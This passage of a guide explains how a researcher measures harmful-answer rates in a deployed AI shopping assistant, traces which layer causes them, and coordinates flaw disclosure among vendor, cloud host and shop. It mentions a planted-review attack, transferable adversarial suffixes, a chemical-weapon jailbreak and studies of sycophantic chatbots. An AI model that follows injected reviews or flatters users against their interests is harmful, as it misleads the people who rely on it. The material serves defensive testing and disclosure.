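To choose a better number, she decides how often she is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, here an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size she expects. For two independent groups of prompts, the number needed in each group is:

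n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful answers, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. In the example:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.04² = 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016 ≈ 373

Another common version of the formula gives 376, so she needs about 375 prompts for each system. She would then expect seven or eight harmful answers from the vendor's service and 22 or 23 from the shop's assistant.

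The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. She would need about 1,140 for each system to distinguish 2% from 4%. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can do these calculations.

### Paired prompts, repeated answers and clean results

The formula above assumes that the two systems get unrelated sets of prompts. In this test they get the same prompts, and some questions are difficult for both. A paired test takes account of this by looking only at the prompts on which the two grades differ. If d is the share of such prompts and δ is the difference between the two rates, the researcher needs about:

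n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If the vendor's service and the shop's assistant fail independently of each other, d is about 7.8% and she needs 378 prompts, so pairing doesn't reduce the number she needs. If the shop's assistant fails on every prompt that the vendor's service fails on, plus some others, d is 4% and she needs 194. She won't know d in advance, so 375 is a cautious choice.

Repeating prompts has the opposite effect. If she sends 125 prompts three times each, she has 375 answers, but they contain less information than answers to 375 different prompts, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. To estimate how many independent answers they are worth, she divides by:

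1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how similar the grades for the same prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If m is 3 and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 2, so her 375 answers give about as much information as 188 answers to separate prompts. To match 375 answers to separate prompts, she would need 250 prompts with three answers each.

She can deal with pairing and repetition together. For each prompt, she subtracts the vendor's share of harmful answers from the shop's, and she averages these differences. To find the margin of error, she has a computer draw prompts at random from her set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as she started with, and recalculate the average. The computer does this thousands of times, and she uses the middle 95% of the averages as the margin. *evalci* can resample in a similar way, keeping all the answers to a prompt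 together. Treating those answers as separate observations would make the result look more certain than it is.

This method can still work poorly when there are few prompts and harmful answers are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot with 20 test items in which an effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resampled data sets but had a p-value of 0.18, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper attributes this to a known problem with calculating standard errors for rare events.

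The shop's assistant may also give no harmful answers during the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong the evidence from such a result is. If 1% of a system's answers are harmful, a test with 299 prompts will miss them all less than 5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. For rarer harms the evidence is much weaker. A system that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time is 77% as likely to pass a test of 520 prompts as one that gives them 0.05% of the time.

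By the same reasoning, 375 clean answers about bleach would suggest that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.8%. This applies only to questions like the ones she asked, and only if her graders can recognize a harmful answer.

### Adding one layer at a time

Comparing the vendor's service with the shop's assistant doesn't show what causes a difference. Klem and Peters had this problem when they studied social sycophancy, the tendency to protect a user's self-image when criticism would be appropriate. Overall, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic in their chat interfaces than through their APIs, while DeepSeek was less so. In one test, DeepSeek told both sides of a personal conflict that they weren't at fault in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in the chat interface. Klem and Peters suspected that hidden instructions to be warm might explain the general pattern,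 but they couldn't tell from their study which part of the products was responsible.

The researcher can get closer to the cause by sending the same prompts to a series of setups, each with one more layer than the last. She starts with the vendor's plain service, then buys the same model through the cloud company, and finally tests the finished assistant. If the shop helps, she can also add the system prompt and the manuals separately. The following results are invented too:

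| Setup | Harmful answers to 375 prompts |
|---|---|
| Vendor's plain service | 8 |
| Same model through the cloud company | 9 |
| Cloud version with the shop's system prompt | 10 |
| Cloud version with the system prompt and manuals | 21 |
| Finished assistant | 23 |

The vendor's service gives eight harmful answers before anyone else has added anything. The largest increase comes with the manuals, and the increases of one or two could easily be due to chance.

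Even the increase from 10 to 21 isn't conclusive if she treats the setups as unrelated groups. She is making four comparisons, so she has four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% limit by four. She would then need about 530 prompts per setup to distinguish 2% from 6%.

But she sent the same prompts each time, so she can check which answers changed. Suppose the ten prompts that failed without the manuals also fail with them, and 11 others fail only with the manuals. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 1,000 tests. She should then read those 11 answers. If most repeat the same wrong sentence from a manual, she has probably found the cause.

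The effect of a layer can depend on the others. When Encarnación and colleagues turned on web search for the safety questions, the API's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 80.6%, but ChatGPT's fell only from 85.9% to 84.4%. The manuals may cause harmful answers only because the system prompt tells the assistant to follow them closely. To check this, the shop can remove only the manuals from the finished assistant, then put them back and change only the system prompt. If each change on its own brings the number of harmful answers down to about ten, the problem depends on both the manuals and the system prompt.

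### What only the shop can see

Without the shop's help, the researcher can't produce the two middle rows, which add the system prompt and manuals. She may find that harmful answers are more common in the finished assistant than in the cloud version, but the two versions differ in the system prompt, the manuals, any fine-tuning and the shop's own filters, so she can't tell which of these caused the increase.

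Even her cloud version may differ from the shop's, which could run in another region or use different filter settings. Abraham and Bucknall list several other things that can change without users seeing it, including how much computing a service uses for each answer and how it routes requests between models. None of the services they studied reported the route in its API responses.

The shop's records could answer many of these questions. For the researcher's own test conversations, it could supply:

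- the model name, version and region for each answer
- the passages the assistant retrieved and the tools it used
- each filter's decision, and the model's reply before any filter changed it
- the temperature and other settings
- the date of every change to the system prompt, manuals or filters during the test

The shop should limit these records to her accounts, so that she doesn't receive other customers' conversations. If it wants to keep the system prompt secret, it can give her a hash, a short code computed from the text. The same text always produces the same hash, so she can confirm without reading the prompt that it didn't change during the test.

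A test copy of the assistant would be even more useful than records. If the shop can switch its manuals and filters on and off in that copy, the researcher can rerun the failed prompts without affecting customers.

### Who should receive the report

In the invented example, the shop should receive a report immediately. Its customers are at risk, and it can correct the manual or stop the assistant from answering questions about mixing products. The vendor should receive one too, because eight of the failures also occur on its own service. The cloud version made little difference, so the cloud company needs only a short notice.

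If most of the harmful answers had first appeared in the cloud version, the cloud company would need the full report. If the researcher can't tell where they come from, she should send the same report to all three companies and explain which layers she couldn't separate. Personal data should go only to the company that already holds it. If the assistant leaks a customer's address, for example, the vendor needs to know how the leak happened but doesn't need the address.

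Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a similar approach, which they developed with 32 other authors. They found that many researchers don't report flaws at all, or tell only one developer when other companies are affected. They proposed a standard report that includes:

- the system and the time of the test
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
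- the policies it violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is
- for harmful output, how often it occurs in response to relevant prompts

The researcher's 6% belongs under the last point, along with the number of prompts and the margin of error. Longpre and Appel also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, including model developers, hosting services and app makers.

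In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a free tool that produces one report for many recipients. It requires only six answers but has room for up to 30. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Claude, for instance, can be reached through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

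When the tool launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It connects to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Experts there review a report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with developers, vendors and the companies that build AI into their products (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). They can also add the flaw to the public catalog of security vulnerabilities. This system would suit the planted review well, but probably not the unequal refunds.

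FLARE-AI is also less helpful to someone who knows only the shop's name, because it suggests recipients based on the affected system named in the report. It leaves to future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning or connections between services. The shop is unlikely to be among the suggested recipients, so the researcher should contact it directly.

### Disputes over responsibility

The vendor may blame the shop's manuals, the shop may say a good model would have noticed the danger, and both could be right. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion apps, argues that model providers and platforms should both test for safety because they control different parts of the risk. In the invented example, the shop can correct the manual, and the vendor can train the model to warn customers about dangerous mixtures whatever the manual recommends.

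The researcher can send her report without first deciding who is at fault. She can ask each company to rerun the failed prompts with its own layer removed or replaced, and to share the results. If the companies still disagree about who is at fault, a neutral coordinator could help.

Companies may also dispute how serious a flaw is, or not reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes both. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers before release. Despite these contacts, they write, developers dispute the severity of its findings and don't promise to act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response. The two are campaigning for better reporting channels and give only the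 researchers' side, but their examples suggest that researchers should plan for a company not replying.

### Flaws that affect other products

Some flaws affect models from different vendors, as well as other businesses that use the same model. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed adversarial suffixes on open-weight models and found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite this finding as an example of how one flaw can affect many systems at once. They found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness.

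The researcher shouldn't try the planted review on other companies' assistants, because her permission covers only this shop. If the vendor's terms allow it, she can use an invented review that no shopper can see to test whether the vendor's plain service has the same weakness. If the service has it, the vendor can warn its other customers and check their instances, some of which may already have filters that block the attack.

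Flaws can also spread through documents. If the dangerous advice came from a manufacturer's manual, other shops may have given the same manual to assistants that run on different models. The manufacturer should also receive a report, though a form for reporting AI flaws is unlikely to list it as a recipient.

### Agreeing on a publication date

If the joint permission doesn't set a publication date, the researcher should propose one to all the companies, perhaps using the 90 days in the 2024 safe-harbor proposal. Without a shared date, the shop might fix the planted-review flaw in two weeks and announce the details when the vendor needed three months, and attackers could use the announcement against other businesses. She should put the date in her first report. Recipients told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need it to set priorities, although only two of the 12 systems included a request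 for it.

The bleach advice is different because customers need the warning immediately and publishing it gives attackers nothing useful. The shop should correct the answer and tell customers without waiting for the vendor to finish working on its model.

The researcher also has to read a reporting channel's terms before she submits anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic both require confidentiality agreements for their bounties on jailbreaks related to weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks and forbids disclosure outside the program without Anthropic's consent. Before submitting the planted-review flaw to a program with similar terms, she would need a written exception allowing her to disclose it to the shop and the cloud company.

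Anthropic has a newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It doesn't require a confidentiality agreement, and it lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Researchers still have to agree on the timing with Anthropic before they publish.

If a company hasn't replied by the deadline, the researcher can publish her results and a general description of the flaw, without the details an attacker would need. For a serious security flaw, she should ask a coordinator for advice before publishing.

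### Retesting after a fix or a silent change

When a company says it has fixed the flaw, the researcher should rerun the test on the shop's assistant and the reference deployment on the same day. If both improve, the vendor has probably changed something. If only the shop's assistant improves, the change is more likely in the cloud version or the shop's own layers.

A few good answers aren't enough to confirm a fix. If the true rate were still 6%, she would have only a 4.5% chance of seeing no harmful answers to 50 prompts, but if it had fallen only to 2%, the chance would be 36%. To show that the rate had fallen from 6% to 2%, she would again need about 375 prompts.

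The company might also have blocked the exact prompts in her report without solving the underlying problem, so she should keep some of her original prompts out of the report and write new versions of the others. Abraham and Bucknall raise the same concern about any fixed set of test questions, since a company's system may do well on those questions while getting worse on others. They write that changing the questions regularly helps but doesn't remove the problem.

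A flaw can also disappear or return without anyone announcing a change, as when the API endpoint that Kirgis and colleagues tested reversed its behavior within two months. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when companies should have to respond to such changes:

- If a system's capabilities or refusals change beyond a set limit, the company repeats the full safety evaluation.
- If its answers to a large set of prompts drift measurably, the company updates its documentation.
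- If the company changes a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the retrieved documents, it discloses this within a fixed time.

The limits are illustrations, and nobody is required to follow these rules yet, but the researcher and the shop can adopt a simple version in their agreement. The shop tells her when it changes a component, and she sends a small set of ordinary questions each month to check for unannounced changes. If a reported change or the answers to her questions concern her, she repeats the full test.

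Her permission therefore has to last beyond the first report, or a ban could prevent the retest, as it did for Tim Boucher.
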